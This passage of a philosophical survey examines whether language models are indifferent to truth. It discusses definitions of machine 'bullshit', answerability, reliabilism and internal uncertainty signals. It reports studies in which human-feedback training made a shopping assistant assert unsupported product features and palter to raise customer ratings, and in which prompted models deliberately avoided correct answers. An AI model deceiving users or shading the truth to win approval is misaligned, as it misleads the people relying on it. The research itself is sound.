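Hicks and colleagues describe a system designed to predict the next word. They say almost nothing about post-training, which is part of what makes ChatGPT a chatbot. In post-training, developers can reward things other than resemblance to human text. If a program can check the answer, as it can for a sum or a piece of code, they can reward the model only when the answer is correct, and not when it merely sounds right.

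The functional argument now counts against the view that language models are indifferent to truth. If selection gives a model its goals, then a model that developers selected for correct answers has correctness among its goals, at least for the kinds of task on which they selected it. The intentional stance supports the same conclusion, since the best way to predict such a model's answer to an easy sum is to do the sum.

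A model could be sensitive to truth even if, as a defender of the indifference view could reply, this training selects for whatever the checker accepts and being correct is only a means to that. Eyes are sensitive to light, even though evolution selected them because seeing helped animals survive and reproduce.

The defender's better reply is that most questions people ask a chatbot have no automatic checker, so developers rely heavily on human preferences for them. *The Polite Liar* (2025) attributes the indifference to this training on preferences rather than to next-word prediction. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training on preferences, rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone, and according to the paper none of these "encode truth". The paper calls the result "structural indifference".

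As stated, this argument is too strong. People who rate answers sometimes know the facts or look them up, and they mark down what they find to be false. Truth therefore does affect the reward, though presumably less when raters can't easily check. Still, the argument is better than the one from next-word prediction, and researchers can test its implication that training on human feedback should weaken the connection between what a model asserts and the information it has.

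Hicks and colleagues' evidence about tools is also dated. They cite tests from 2023 in which connecting ChatGPT to the mathematical software Wolfram Alpha improved its simple mathematics only moderately, partly because it garbled the queries it sent. They also cite reports that chatbots with search engines still made things up. They doubted that OpenAI's plan to train models to reason step by step would solve the problem completely, or that the result would still be a language model in the same sense.

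Developers now routinely train models to reason in this way, and chatbots commonly include search and code tools. Simple mathematics is therefore no longer a good example of a task that a model with tools can't do. Models still fabricate, and a later section covers how far retrieval reduces this, but the old failures don't show that better inputs are bound to fail.

One of their points holds regardless of the date, which is that a model writes a search query by the same process as everything else, so it can search for the wrong thing or misread the results. People make these mistakes too. A better test is whether the model's answer changes in the right way when the retrieved document changes. If it does, the document is doing more than making the text convincing.

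### Bullshitting without a mind

Fisher thinks Hicks and colleagues are broadly right but reached their conclusion too quickly. Indifference may be an attitude, in which case something without a mind can't have it. A bullshitter also has to *say* something. Wind in the trees can make a "shhh" sound, but it isn't telling anyone to be quiet, because saying something normally requires an intention to communicate.

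Fisher therefore proposes a definition that doesn't mention mental states. *Mindless bullshitting* is answering a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. Ordinary next-word generation fits this definition. In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time John Major, a former British prime minister, fell in a pond. Fisher knew of no such event. ChatGPT described an outing in the summer of 1992, a misstep at the water's edge, laughing onlookers and Major's good-natured smile.

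In November the same prompt produced a reply that there was no record of this happening. Fisher first thought ChatGPT had begun checking its answers, but other users could still get false stories from similar prompts. Even so, the example illustrates how a system could avoid mindless bullshitting, by checking a draft against outside sources before showing it to the user or by passing on a statement it has retrieved. This would apply even if the sources were bad and the answer false, just as a person who believes a bad newspaper is mistaken but isn't bullshitting.

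Under Fisher's definition, a true answer can still be defective. A chatbot is bullshitting if it produces the right title of Kalai's dissertation without any check, but not if it retrieves the wrong title from Microsoft's website. A definition based on process should imply this, though it may sound odd.

It is harder to decide what counts as an assessment of truth. The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tested removes many false answers without using anything outside the model. A network might also do something similar internally before it produces a word. Evidence on whether models internally represent what they don't know bears on whether any network does this. If one does, even unaided text generation could include an assessment of truth, and Fisher's definition would cover much less than it first appears to.

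### Judging the output instead

Daniel Tigard argues in *AI and Ethics* (2025) that critics have been too quick to conclude that language models are bullshitting. David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan, also in 2025, agree with the critics that the models produce bullshit but would look for it in the text, not in the process behind it. Wyatt summarises their reasons in a set of lecture slides, *Output first*. Calling models wholly indifferent to truth is misleading, because models that developers tune for correctness do appear to track it. Comparing them with human bullshitters is also misleading, because a human bullshitter can at least care about truth. And if everything a model produces is bullshit, the word no longer separates bad output from good.

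Wyatt illustrates this last point with two cases. In one, ChatGPT lists five recent articles on theories of truth, none of which exist. In the other, Claude is asked to review a draft paper like a tough referee and finds serious flaws that the author had missed. Most people would call the list bullshit and the review helpful, but Hicks and colleagues have to call both bullshit.

Gunkel and Coghlan don't give a detailed definition, so Wyatt proposes that an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it fails to further any of the inquiry's aims. This definition handles the two cases well. However, a careful scientist's reasonable but mistaken claim may also further no aim of the inquiry, and calling it bullshit would erase the difference between bullshit and honest error, which was Frankfurt's subject. The definition also excludes a lucky guess that gives the right birthday,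 because the guess furthers the inquiry. Judging only the output therefore means giving up the claim that true answers can be defective, which leaves little disagreement with the incentive view on that point.

### Actors, singers and compasses

Andrew Routledge, a political theorist at the University of Liverpool, argues in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025) that none of these replies fully answers Hicks and colleagues on their own terms. He argues instead that their account has implausible implications and that calling chatbots bullshitters does harm in education. He makes the case more briefly in *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (2025), for Times Higher Education.

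Routledge argues that indifference to truth isn't enough for bullshit. Frankfurt's bullshitter sacrifices truth for some other goal, and without that motive the concept loses its moral force. Actors rehearsing a script and people singing lyrics are indifferent to whether the words are true, but they aren't bullshitting. Routledge says chatbots have no such motive either.

The actors and singers are weaker counterexamples than they look, because everyone knows they aren't making assertions, whereas people who ask a chatbot a factual question take the reply as an answer. Hicks and colleagues could, without weakening their argument, limit their definition to text that readers will take as factual.

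Routledge's other, stronger argument compares a language model to a compass. A compass doesn't understand geography and responds only to a magnetic field, but it still helps people find north. A language model responds only to patterns in text, but the most likely word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the one that makes the sentence true. A system can track truth indirectly, so the fact that a model predicts words doesn't show that its output is independent of the facts.

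How well a language model tracks the truth depends on the fact. If Einstein had been born on a different day, the training text would give that date and so would the models. For a person whose birthday appears nowhere in the training text, a model would give the same date whatever the truth was, and its answer would look just like one that does track the truth. "Indifferent" describes answers of this second kind quite well, but neither "indifferent" nor "truth-tracking" is a good description of the whole model.

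Routledge's practical objection is that dismissing all the output as bullshit encourages universities to impose bans that won't work. In a 2025 survey, 88% of undergraduates had used generative AI for an assessment, up from 53% a year earlier. Routledge would prefer words for particular faults, such as "botsplaining" for confident explanation without any basis. This may be good advice for teachers, but it doesn't address whether Hicks and colleagues are right about the models.

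### Measuring indifference

Researchers can try to measure indifference if it means that a model's assertions don't depend on the facts, or on what the model takes the facts to be. *Measuring Bullshit in the Language Games played by ChatGPT* (Trevisan, Giddens et al., 2024) made an early attempt, using statistical text analysis of the chatbot's language. This kind of analysis can detect a bullshitter's style, but a sincere person may also write in that style.

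*Machine Bullshit*, by Kaiqu Liang and colleagues at Princeton and Berkeley, compares what a model asserts with what it "believes". To estimate belief, they put a statement to the model as a multiple-choice question and record the probability, p, that it gives to the statement's being true. They also record whether the model's explicit claim is that the statement is true (y = 1) or false (y = 0). Their Bullshit Index is

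BI = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between p and y:

r = √(q(1 − q)) · (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ

Here μ₁ is the average belief in the statements the model claims are true, μ₀ is the average for those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and q is the share of statements it claims are true. The vertical bars mean that the sign of r doesn't count.

An invented example shows how the index behaves. Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1.

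| Claims about the four statements | r | Bullshit Index |
|---|---|---|
| True, true, false, false | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| False, false, true, true | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| True, false, false, true | 0 | 1 |
| True, true, true, false | 0.65 | 0.35 |

The first row shows a sincere speaker and the second a consistent liar. Both have a low index, which fits Frankfurt's idea that liars attend to the truth. In the third row, the claims are unrelated to the beliefs. A model that is sincerely wrong would also have a low index, because the index compares claims with beliefs, not with the world.

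For the main experiment, Liang and colleagues simulated an online shop in which an assistant helps a customer choose among three products. Across 3,600 scenarios, the assistant either knew that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, knew that it didn't, or had no information about the feature. They compared Meta's small Llama models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. For Llama-3-8b, the share of replies claiming that the cheapest product had the feature changed as follows.

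| What the assistant knew | Before feedback training | After |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. The model's measured beliefs changed much less than its claims did, so Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become more "uncommitted to reporting" the truth than confused about it. Customer ratings also improved, and the share of replies with a perfect rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%.

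This is good evidence for the version of the indifference view in *The Polite Liar*, at least for training that rewards a customer's immediate satisfaction. It is harder to reconcile with the original version, that next-word prediction makes a model indifferent to truth, because the assistant's claims followed its information fairly closely before the feedback training. However, the models are small and old, and the experiment doesn't show what happens when developers also reward correct answers.

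The index also doesn't distinguish a model that has lowered its threshold for making claims from one whose claims are unrelated to its beliefs, though the two call for different remedies. In the last row of the invented example, the model still ranks the statements correctly and has only lowered its threshold for claiming that one is true. This raises the index from 0.01 to 0.35, a little more than the rise in the experiment. The trained Llama model looks partly like this, since it still claimed the feature most often when the product had it and least often when the product lacked it. Penalties for wrong answers, which the incentive view proposes, could in principle raise the threshold again. They would do much less for a model whose claims were unrelated to its beliefs, because it could abstain more often but not choose better when to abstain.

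Liang and colleagues also looked for four kinds of bullshit, including *paltering*, or misleading people with true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. In the shop, paltering rose by 57.8% after the feedback training and became the most harmful of the four, and its effect on the quality of customers' choices nearly doubled. So true statements can do more damage than unsupported ones, and a test that checks only for falsehood would miss paltering. But someone who picks out true facts to mislead is paying close attention to the truth, so paltering seems closer to lying than to indifference. Another language model labelled the responses for these results. It usually agreed with the majority of human raters, although the raters often disagreed among themselves.

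Other experiments give models a reason to mislead, or tell them to. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tested eight models on a game from economics. A sender knows a number and sends a message to a receiver, who then acts on it. The sender does best if the receiver overshoots the number by a fixed amount. In theory, the sender should be vague and reveal only a range. By default, the models instead reported the number plus the desired overshoot. A receiver who knows the overshoot can subtract it and recover the number exactly. Taken literally, these messages are false, but they depend completely on the truth, so the sender is lying ineffectively rather than bullshitting. The game also rewarded this kind of honesty, so the result doesn't show what models would do where vagueness is rewarded more.

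Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, asked three models 210 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When told to play a truth-teller, the models chose the right answer at least 99.9% of the time. When told to play a "bullshitter" who has no regard for truth, Gemma was right 11.9% of the time, Qwen 41.2% and GPT-OSS 76.1%. Random choice would give 25%. If the models had been equally indifferent to truth in both roles, changing the role should have made little difference. However, the questions were easy, and the experiment did not test the models without a role.

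The instruction also did not reliably produce indifference. Gemma scored well below chance, which means it was avoiding the right answers, as a liar would. Morales and colleagues had expected the bullshitters to write the least intermediate reasoning, since they wouldn't need to keep track of the truth. But all three models wrote more as bullshitters than as truth-tellers, from about 10% more for Gemma to four times as much for Qwen. Some of the extra reasoning was about how to play the part. In one trace, Qwen's reasoning considers whether a bullshitter should answer correctly or "just say something".

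## The view that the text lacks a source and a speaker who answers for it

A chatbot that checked every draft against good sources would not be bullshitting by Fisher's definition, but it could still give a builder the wrong load limit for an elevator. If a human engineer had supplied the figure, the builder could ask for the calculation and insist on a correction, and the engineer might lose work over the mistake. The chatbot can generate a calculation and an apology, but the calculation may not be how it arrived at the figure, and it faces no consequences for the mistake. On the answerability view, the lack of a speaker who answers for the figure is a defect even if the figure is right.

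### The argument step by step

People learn much of what they know from other people. Suppose a stranger tells a traveller that the last train leaves at 11.40. The traveller often can't check this, but can ask how the stranger knows. If the stranger made the time up, the stranger did something wrong, even if the train does leave at 11.40.

Put together from several writers, the argument has four steps:

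1. A claim needs warrant as well as truth. A lucky guess may be true, but the guesser wasn't entitled to state it as fact.
2. People who accept a claim on someone's word rely partly on the speaker's having a basis for it, and partly on being able to hold the speaker to it.
3. A language model's answer reads like the word of such a speaker, but its fluency is not evidence that it has a basis or that anyone will answer for it.
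4. Someone who accepts the answer because it reads well therefore lacks the usual warrant, whether the answer is true or false.

The conclusion applies to a reader who has only the text to go on. Someone who looks up Kalai's dissertation is justified by its title page, however the chatbot arrived at its answer. The argument also combines having evidence for a statement with having someone who answers for it, though a statement can have one without the other. A press officer may answer for a statement without any evidence for it, and an unsigned note may rest on excellent evidence even though nobody will defend it.

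The philosopher Robert Brandom supports this view's starting point in *Articulating Reasons* (2000). People can ask whether an assertion is true, but they can also ask whether the speaker was entitled to make it, for example because the speaker had good evidence. For Brandom, a speaker who asserts a claim commits to justifying it if challenged and gives listeners permission to repeat it. A listener who repeats the claim and is challenged can pass the challenge back to the speaker.

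This view explains why repeating a chatbot's answer is odd. Suppose a student copies a dissertation title from a chatbot into an essay and an examiner questions it. The student can point to the chatbot, but can't trace the title any further unless a document supports it or a person answers for it.

The argument doesn't depend much on whether a claim needs warrant, which some philosophers would dispute. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) lists several rival rules for when a person may assert something. A truth rule permits only true claims, a warrant rule only claims for which the speaker has warrant, and a knowledge rule only claims the speaker knows to be true. Someone who guesses the right dissertation title breaks the warrant and knowledge rules but not the truth rule. A defender of the truth rule can still call the guess reckless, since most such guesses would be false.

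The claim about relying on a speaker is more contentious. The philosopher Richard Moran holds that a person who tells you something offers an assurance, which is a different kind of reason to believe it from evidence such as a footprint. If Moran is right, text that no one answers for can't give that kind of reason. Other philosophers think a listener needs only a reliable source.

### Coherence and contact

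Jovanović, an independent researcher, bases a theory of hallucination on what model-generated text lacks. The abstract of *The Hallucination Regime*, a preprint from February 2026, describes a condition in which people mistake coherence for contact with reality. It places the problem in readers and institutions as well as in models, because fluent models "make it easy to outsource judgment itself".

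A forum post by Jovanović, *Coherence without contact*, explains the two terms. Coherence means that something is intelligible and sounds right. Contact means that a system has to pay costs, accept evidence that it is wrong and revise when contradicted. According to the abstract, coherence goes wrong when three things do not hold it in check:

- *Source and answerability*, which the abstract treats as a single element.
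- *A hard-floor constraint*, or "non-negotiable pushback".
- *Repair*, the capacity to retract a claim and update "under cost".

Jovanović concludes that citations, retrieval and disclaimers can improve the surface of an answer without restoring any obligation. Whether citations can at least supply the missing source is partly an empirical question.

This view is a framework, and the abstract reports no measurements. The post includes a request for counterexamples, such as a highly persuasive system that people can still reliably correct. One way to test the framework is to check whether its three elements are always missing together.

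How far a model is out of contact with reality depends on the task and the tools around it. When an AI coding agent runs a program it has written, the program passes its tests or fails them, and fluent text can't change the result. That is a hard constraint, at least as far as the tests go. If the agent then rewrites the code until it works, it has made a repair of sorts, but it has lost nothing by failing, so it doesn't meet the condition that error must bring a loss. When a model answers a question about an obscure dissertation, by contrast, nothing tests the answer until somebody looks it up.

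If a user points out that a birthday is wrong, a chatbot may retract it and give the right date for the rest of the conversation. The correction doesn't normally change the model, so another user can get the same wrong date a minute later. Developers may train a later model on such corrections, but then the developers have made the repair, not the chatbot. *Beyond Bullshit*, a paper on chatbot apologies, argues that chatbots aren't the kind of linguistic or moral agents that can apologise. A person who apologises sincerely commits to trying not to repeat the mistake, and a model can't make that commitment if it won't retain the conversation.

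### Epistemia and the seven differences

Quattrociocchi and colleagues use the word "Epistemia" for plausible language taking the place of evaluation, and the term also covers the effect on the user. A search engine leaves the user to compare documents and decide which to believe, whereas a chatbot returns one finished answer and gives the user "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment". Quattrociocchi and colleagues think this effect persists even when the answers are accurate, because the harm lies in skipping the evaluation.

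Encyclopedia readers also get a finished answer without doing much evaluation themselves, but editors and contributors have already evaluated it. The objection to language models must therefore be that nobody evaluated the answer, not just that the user didn't. To support this objection, Quattrociocchi and colleagues divide judgement into seven stages and find a "fault line" between people and models at each.

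| Fault line | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from perception and social cues | Start from text |
| Parsing | Pick out objects, people and intentions in a situation | Split a string into tokens |
| Experience | Use memories and an intuitive grasp of physics and psychology | Use statistical associations learned from language |
| Motivation | Have emotions, goals and values | Have no aims of their own |
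| Causality | Reason about causes and about what would have happened otherwise | Rely on correlations in text |
| Metacognition | Notice their own uncertainty and can withhold judgement | Cannot monitor uncertainty and must produce an output |
| Value | Judge in the light of their morals and of real stakes | Have no stake in the result |

A person who hears "say that again and see what happens" recognizes the threat from the speaker's voice and posture. A model that receives only a transcript may treat the sentence as neutral.

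The differences in parsing, causality and metacognition are largely claims about what models can do, and better models could prove them wrong. Quattrociocchi and colleagues write, for instance, that models are notoriously reluctant to admit ignorance, yet GPT-5-mini left most of the SimpleQA questions unanswered. They also regard a statement such as "I'm not sure" as a linguistic construction with no confidence signal behind it, which researchers can investigate. But no test score would give a model something to lose, so the answerability view is stronger on motivation and value than on the other five differences.

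Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, call transformers "coherence engines" because their design makes each new token fit the ones before it but ties none of them to the world. Drawing on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, they argue that people understand things through time, mood and practical concern, while a transformer has only a "flat" web of relations between tokens. If a prompt states that Aristotle learned from Galileo, a model may generate an explanation of how this shaped Aristotle's philosophy, although Aristotle died almost 1,900 years before Galileo was born. The same model often gives the right dates when asked for them directly.

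Ackermann and Emanuilov acknowledge that leading models are now less likely to make this mistake, but credit the improvement to "scaffolding" such as retrieval and reinforcement learning. If successes are attributed to the scaffolding and failures to the architecture, hardly any result could refute the theory. They do propose a fairer test, looking for the predicted failures in models without such additions. Their examples from GPT-4 are weak evidence, since several aren't false statements. In one, a man in a story has put on his coat, and GPT-4 continues by having him pick up a vacuum cleaner and go to the opera, which is odd but not false.

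Thomas Gessler's account sounds similar, since it treats hallucination as the expected result of forcing a system to answer when no answer is justified. But in Gessler's account, the system lacks a legitimate way not to answer. Developers can supply one by rewarding abstention, so this version of the structural claim is close to the incentive view.

### Comparing like with like

Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept the warning about Epistemia but object to how Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare humans with language models. The comparison includes the human's body, colleagues, history and institutions but leaves out the search tools, users and organisations that surround the model in practice. Some of the gap between human and model therefore comes from the way the comparison is set up.

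Cabitza and Colombo argue that warrant belongs to the whole practice of using a language model, so describing the inside of the model can't show that the practice lacks it. Telescopes and databases don't perceive or remember as people do, but they are indispensable to science because people decide what goes into them, check what comes out and take responsibility for using it. Cabitza and Colombo would likewise ask which task people have delegated to a language model, and who interprets, verifies and answers for the result. They still deny that the model itself understands anything or bears responsibility.

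They also think that Quattrociocchi and colleagues idealise people. People mistake correlation for causation, express too much confidence and fail to suspend judgement when they should. Written records, replication and hostile reviewers catch many of these mistakes. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI* (2026) adds that people experience memory, inference and intuition all as knowledge, so a conclusion "feels like a fact". Models learn from text in which people seldom marked which of these a claim came from.

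A more radical reply holds that people and models differ here only in degree. Any reasoner with limited information has to decide how much confidence is enough to act on. People learn to do this from the consequences of their mistakes, and models learn it from statistical patterns. On this account, a model that abstains when its confidence is below a threshold is doing the same kind of thing as a cautious person, and the only remaining question is which of them does it better.

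The reply is a strong answer to the claim that models can't withhold judgement, but a weaker one to the point about stakes, since even a well-calibrated model loses nothing when it is wrong. Stakes don't neatly separate people from machines, though. Nobody answers for an unsigned note, even though a person wrote it, and sensible readers give it little weight until they have checked it. The note lacks a practice that connects it to evidence and to someone responsible. A chatbot's answer may lack one too, but a hospital or a newspaper can sometimes provide one without changing the model.

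### Whether a chatbot can assert anything

If chatbots could make assertions in the full sense, they might also be able to answer for them. According to Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI Assertion*, an entity can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and the people or systems it deals with can sanction it. A model that has only been pretrained fails the first requirement, though further training for correctness may allow it to pass.

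As Williams and Bayne (2024) explain in *Chatting with Bots*, Butlin and Viebahn think a speaker is open to sanction only if listeners keep track of its credibility, it is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for it. Users keep track of chatbots' credibility, and human feedback in training shapes chatbots' behaviour. Butlin and Viebahn think the chatbots they considered fail only because losing credibility doesn't harm them. They imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting bad readings, which cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. The thermometer responds to criticism, but it would be strange to say that anyone had punished it. Harm would probably require a system to be conscious or to care about something, and Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think chatbots meet either condition.

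Williams and Bayne think that this kind of argument draws too sharp a line between asserting and not asserting. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about the day is doing something like asserting, even though they may not grasp the norms of assertion and have no reputation to protect. Williams and Bayne call this *proto-assertion* and apply the term to chatbots, which can defend a claim, explain it and withdraw it under challenge. The description is sensible but doesn't help people who build chatbots much, because adults don't rely on a toddler's word for anything important, and when they do act on it, they take responsibility themselves.

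Perhaps, then, somebody else makes the assertion through the chatbot. Philip Nickel compares machine speech to an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy flour and is responsible for what she says. The comparison fits a police department that lets an AI system issue traffic fines and stands behind them. It fits a general chatbot less well, as Williams and Bayne point out, because no person at the company wrote or approved the particular sentence. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that people can't make sense of their exchanges with chatbots without treating the chatbots themselves as responsible. It concludes that either the notion of responsibility must become broader or chatbot output isn't real speech. Courts and publishers can assign responsibility without settling this question.

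Zheng, Beaver and others have tested whether models grasp what asserting requires of a speaker. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which the philosopher G. E. Moore made famous. Such a sentence can be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it, because asserting that it is raining presents the speaker as believing it. The absurdity disappears if the speaker is only reading "It is raining" from a worksheet and then adds that they don't believe it.

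Twelve models judged sentences built from 200 statements. On average, they accepted the Moore sentences more often when a speaker called Robin was reading them aloud than when Robin was asserting them, by 53 percentage points with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched on and 40 with it off. For ordinary coherent sentences, the increase was only 6 and 15 points respectively. The models were therefore responding to whether Robin was reading or asserting, not just to the wording.

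Zheng and colleagues then asked each model what a speaker in a given situation could say, and separately what situation would lead a speaker to say a given sentence. When Robin's evidence supported a statement but Robin believed the opposite, the models answered that Robin could assert only the opposite, tying assertion to belief even against the evidence. But when given the Moore sentence, they inferred a speaker in Robin's position, who according to their other answers wouldn't say it. Moore's name also appeared in some models' reasoning in more than 89% of cases. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox "as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers".

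This supports the claim that a model can talk fluently about commitment without consistently understanding it. It doesn't show that a chatbot can't be held answerable for what it says, since a person can be answerable without understanding the theory of assertion. A model that passed every part of the test would still face no consequences for saying something false.

### Thermometers and reliability

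People learn the temperature from a thermometer, even though it makes no assertions and can't be held responsible for its readings. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) suggests that conversation with a chatbot is a kind of make-believe, and connects learning from chatbots with learning from scientific instruments. If that is right, the lack of a speaker may not matter.

Reliabilists such as Alvin Goldman hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Jennifer Lackey applies a similar idea to testimony with the example of a teacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it accurately from good sources. The pupils seem to gain knowledge even though the teacher doesn't believe the lesson. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) makes the related point about chatbots that the attitudes behind an assertion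 "may well be epiphenomenal" to how listeners get knowledge from it, meaning that they may make no difference. The paper discusses why an airport announcement should count as an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does.

These examples show that a listener can gain knowledge without a sincere speaker. They do less to show that a listener can gain it without anyone answering for the claim. The school chose the syllabus and would have to respond to complaints about it. The airport has to deal with passengers who miss a flight because of a wrong announcement. Even a thermometer has a maker, and a laboratory can check it against a standard and send it back.

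Laurence BonJour objects to reliabilism with the case of Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no reason to think he is one. Norman finds himself believing that the president is in New York. The belief is true and comes from a reliable process, but it still seems unreasonable for him to hold it. A user who knows nothing about a chatbot's record is in a similar position, but one who has seen it answer thousands of similar questions correctly has reason to think it reliable. A good track record can therefore partly replace a speaker's assurance.

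It is hard to decide which questions are similar. In an invented example, a model gets 99% of famous people's birthdays right and 20% of obscure people's, and 90% of the questions are about famous people. The model is right about 91% of the time overall, but someone who relied on that figure for an obscure person's birthday would be badly misled. A thermometer has a stated range in which its accuracy is known, but a language model gives both kinds of date in the same tone and doesn't indicate where its answers stop being reliable.

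Reliabilism therefore rules out the conclusion that all model output lacks warrant. When a model is reliable and the user has good reason to think so, its true answers are not defective merely because the model faces no consequences for being wrong. The answerability argument still has force where reliability is uneven, because readers then need a way to tell good answers from bad ones. One way to do this with a human expert is to ask for reasons.

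### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Asking for reasons helps most when the reasons are connected to the answer. Philosophers call this connection the *basing relation*. A belief is based on evidence if the person holds it because of that evidence. Someone can have good evidence for a true belief but hold it for another reason, such as wishful thinking.

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) examined this in two tasks. In one, a language model tried to make programs run faster by choosing among 12 instructions to a compiler, the software that turns code into a form a computer can run. In the other, it adjusted 24 settings that control how a neural network trains. In each round, the model chose an action and explained why it should work. Chacón Sartori recorded how often the action improved the result and how often the measurements changed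 as the explanation predicted.

| Task | Action improved the result | Explanation matched the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs | 72% | 41% |
| Training a neural network | 60% | 90% |

In one program, the model proposed a change to reduce cache misses, which occur when a processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the cache miss rate stayed at about 22.2%, so the change had worked for some other reason. In the training task, the model correctly identified unstable training from a jump in the gradients, the signals used to adjust the network. It responded with gradient clipping, which limits their size, but the network's error rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

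Explanations and actions evidently can differ in quality, since the explanations were better in one task and the actions were better in the other. Chacón Sartori suggests that the direction differed because training metrics reveal causes much more directly than a processor's performance counters do. But the tasks also differed in other ways, including the number of options, and two tasks can't show how common the pattern is. The scoring is also rough, with an uncertainty that Chacón Sartori estimates at 10 to 15 percentage points. The study did not measure coherence separately, because the required format was supposed to make every explanation coherent.

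Chacón Sartori goes further and concludes that the model's actions lack a proper basis in its explanations. The training example doesn't support this. Gradient clipping is a standard remedy for a jump in the gradients, so the model's action seems to follow from its diagnosis, even though clipping failed. A more direct test would be to change the explanation and check whether the action changes with it.

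People also give reasons that aren't the real ones. In research Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published in 1977, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when asked why. Even a person's sincere account of a decision is therefore not a reliable record of how they made it.

Reasons can still be useful when another person can check them. The engineer's calculation helps the builder because a second engineer can redo it, whatever the first engineer was thinking. A chatbot's calculation can help in the same way, even if the chatbot produced the figure by some other method. If the calculation is sound, the builder is justified in accepting the load limit, but only someone who agrees to sign the plans can be held responsible for it.

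## Whether models register what they do not know

Readers can't check a birthday given by a chatbot by redoing the work, as they could with a calculation. For answers like this, a lot depends on whether the model has an internal signal that distinguishes well-learned facts from guesses. If it does, and its output changes with that signal, then "indifferent to truth" is too strong a description. If it doesn't, "I'm not sure" is only another likely phrase, as Quattrociocchi and colleagues hold, and training that rewards abstention would have very little signal to reinforce.

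A model could have a signal that it does not know something without using that signal, or use it without reporting it. Evidence for one of these three abilities is easy to mistake for evidence of another.

Researchers usually score a signal by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the signal rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect signal scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

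### How far repeated answers scatter

One way to look for signs that a model is guessing is to repeat a question and compare the answers, which requires no access to the model's internals. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the same birthday three times, it gave three different dates, which suggests it was guessing.

Counting different answers isn't quite enough, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore measure the spread of meanings. Their software samples ten answers to a question and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, which a language model or a purpose-built program judges. If a share pᵢ of the answers falls in group i, the semantic entropy is

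SE = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

This simpler version only counts answers, while the full version also weights them by the probability the model gave them. Semantic entropy is 0 when all ten answers mean the same thing and ln 10, or about 2.30, when all ten differ in meaning. The examples below are invented.

| Ten sampled answers | Entropy over wordings | Entropy over meanings |
|---|---|---|
| "Portugal", worded in ten ways | 2.30 | 0 |
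| Four dissertation titles, given 4, 3, 2 and 1 times | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| The same wrong title ten times | 0 | 0 |

The first row shows why grouping by meaning helps. The bottom row shows that the method cannot catch an error the model makes every time, such as a popular misconception it learned from its training text.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true. In one example, Llama 2 was asked what the STARD10 protein does and variously answered that it regulates cell growth signals, the cell's skeleton, genetic recombination and fat metabolism. The software can also group answers incorrectly. When some answers dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998, it counted them as different meanings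 and flagged a correct answer.

The same information seems to be available from a single answer. At each token, a model's probabilities may be concentrated on one continuation or spread over many. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) combines the average spread over an answer with the largest spread at any one token into a score. On ten models and eight sets of questions, this score did about as well as methods that need several samples. A model's probabilities therefore carry some information about whether it is guessing, which ordinary sampling discards after picking each token.

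Post-training doesn't seem necessary for this. In *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026) sampled 150 answers to each of 200 questions from ten models that had only been pretrained. They found that when a model sometimes got a question right, its right answers were closer together in meaning than its wrong ones. Some of this clustering is expected, since a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. But the result does show that a model can give a false answer to a question it can also answer correctly.

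In all three studies, an outside program makes the comparisons. The studies show that a model's probabilities contain a signal, but not whether the model uses it.

### Probes for truth

A language model computes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called a *hidden state*. A *probe* is a small classifier, often a weighted sum, that researchers train on these numbers to predict something about the text.

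*Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) summarises the founding work. Azaria and Mitchell found that hidden states can predict whether a model's output is likely to be false. Burns and colleagues found a truth signal without labels marking which statements were true, using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Li and colleagues then shifted hidden states in a "truthful" direction during text generation, which showed that the signal could affect the output.

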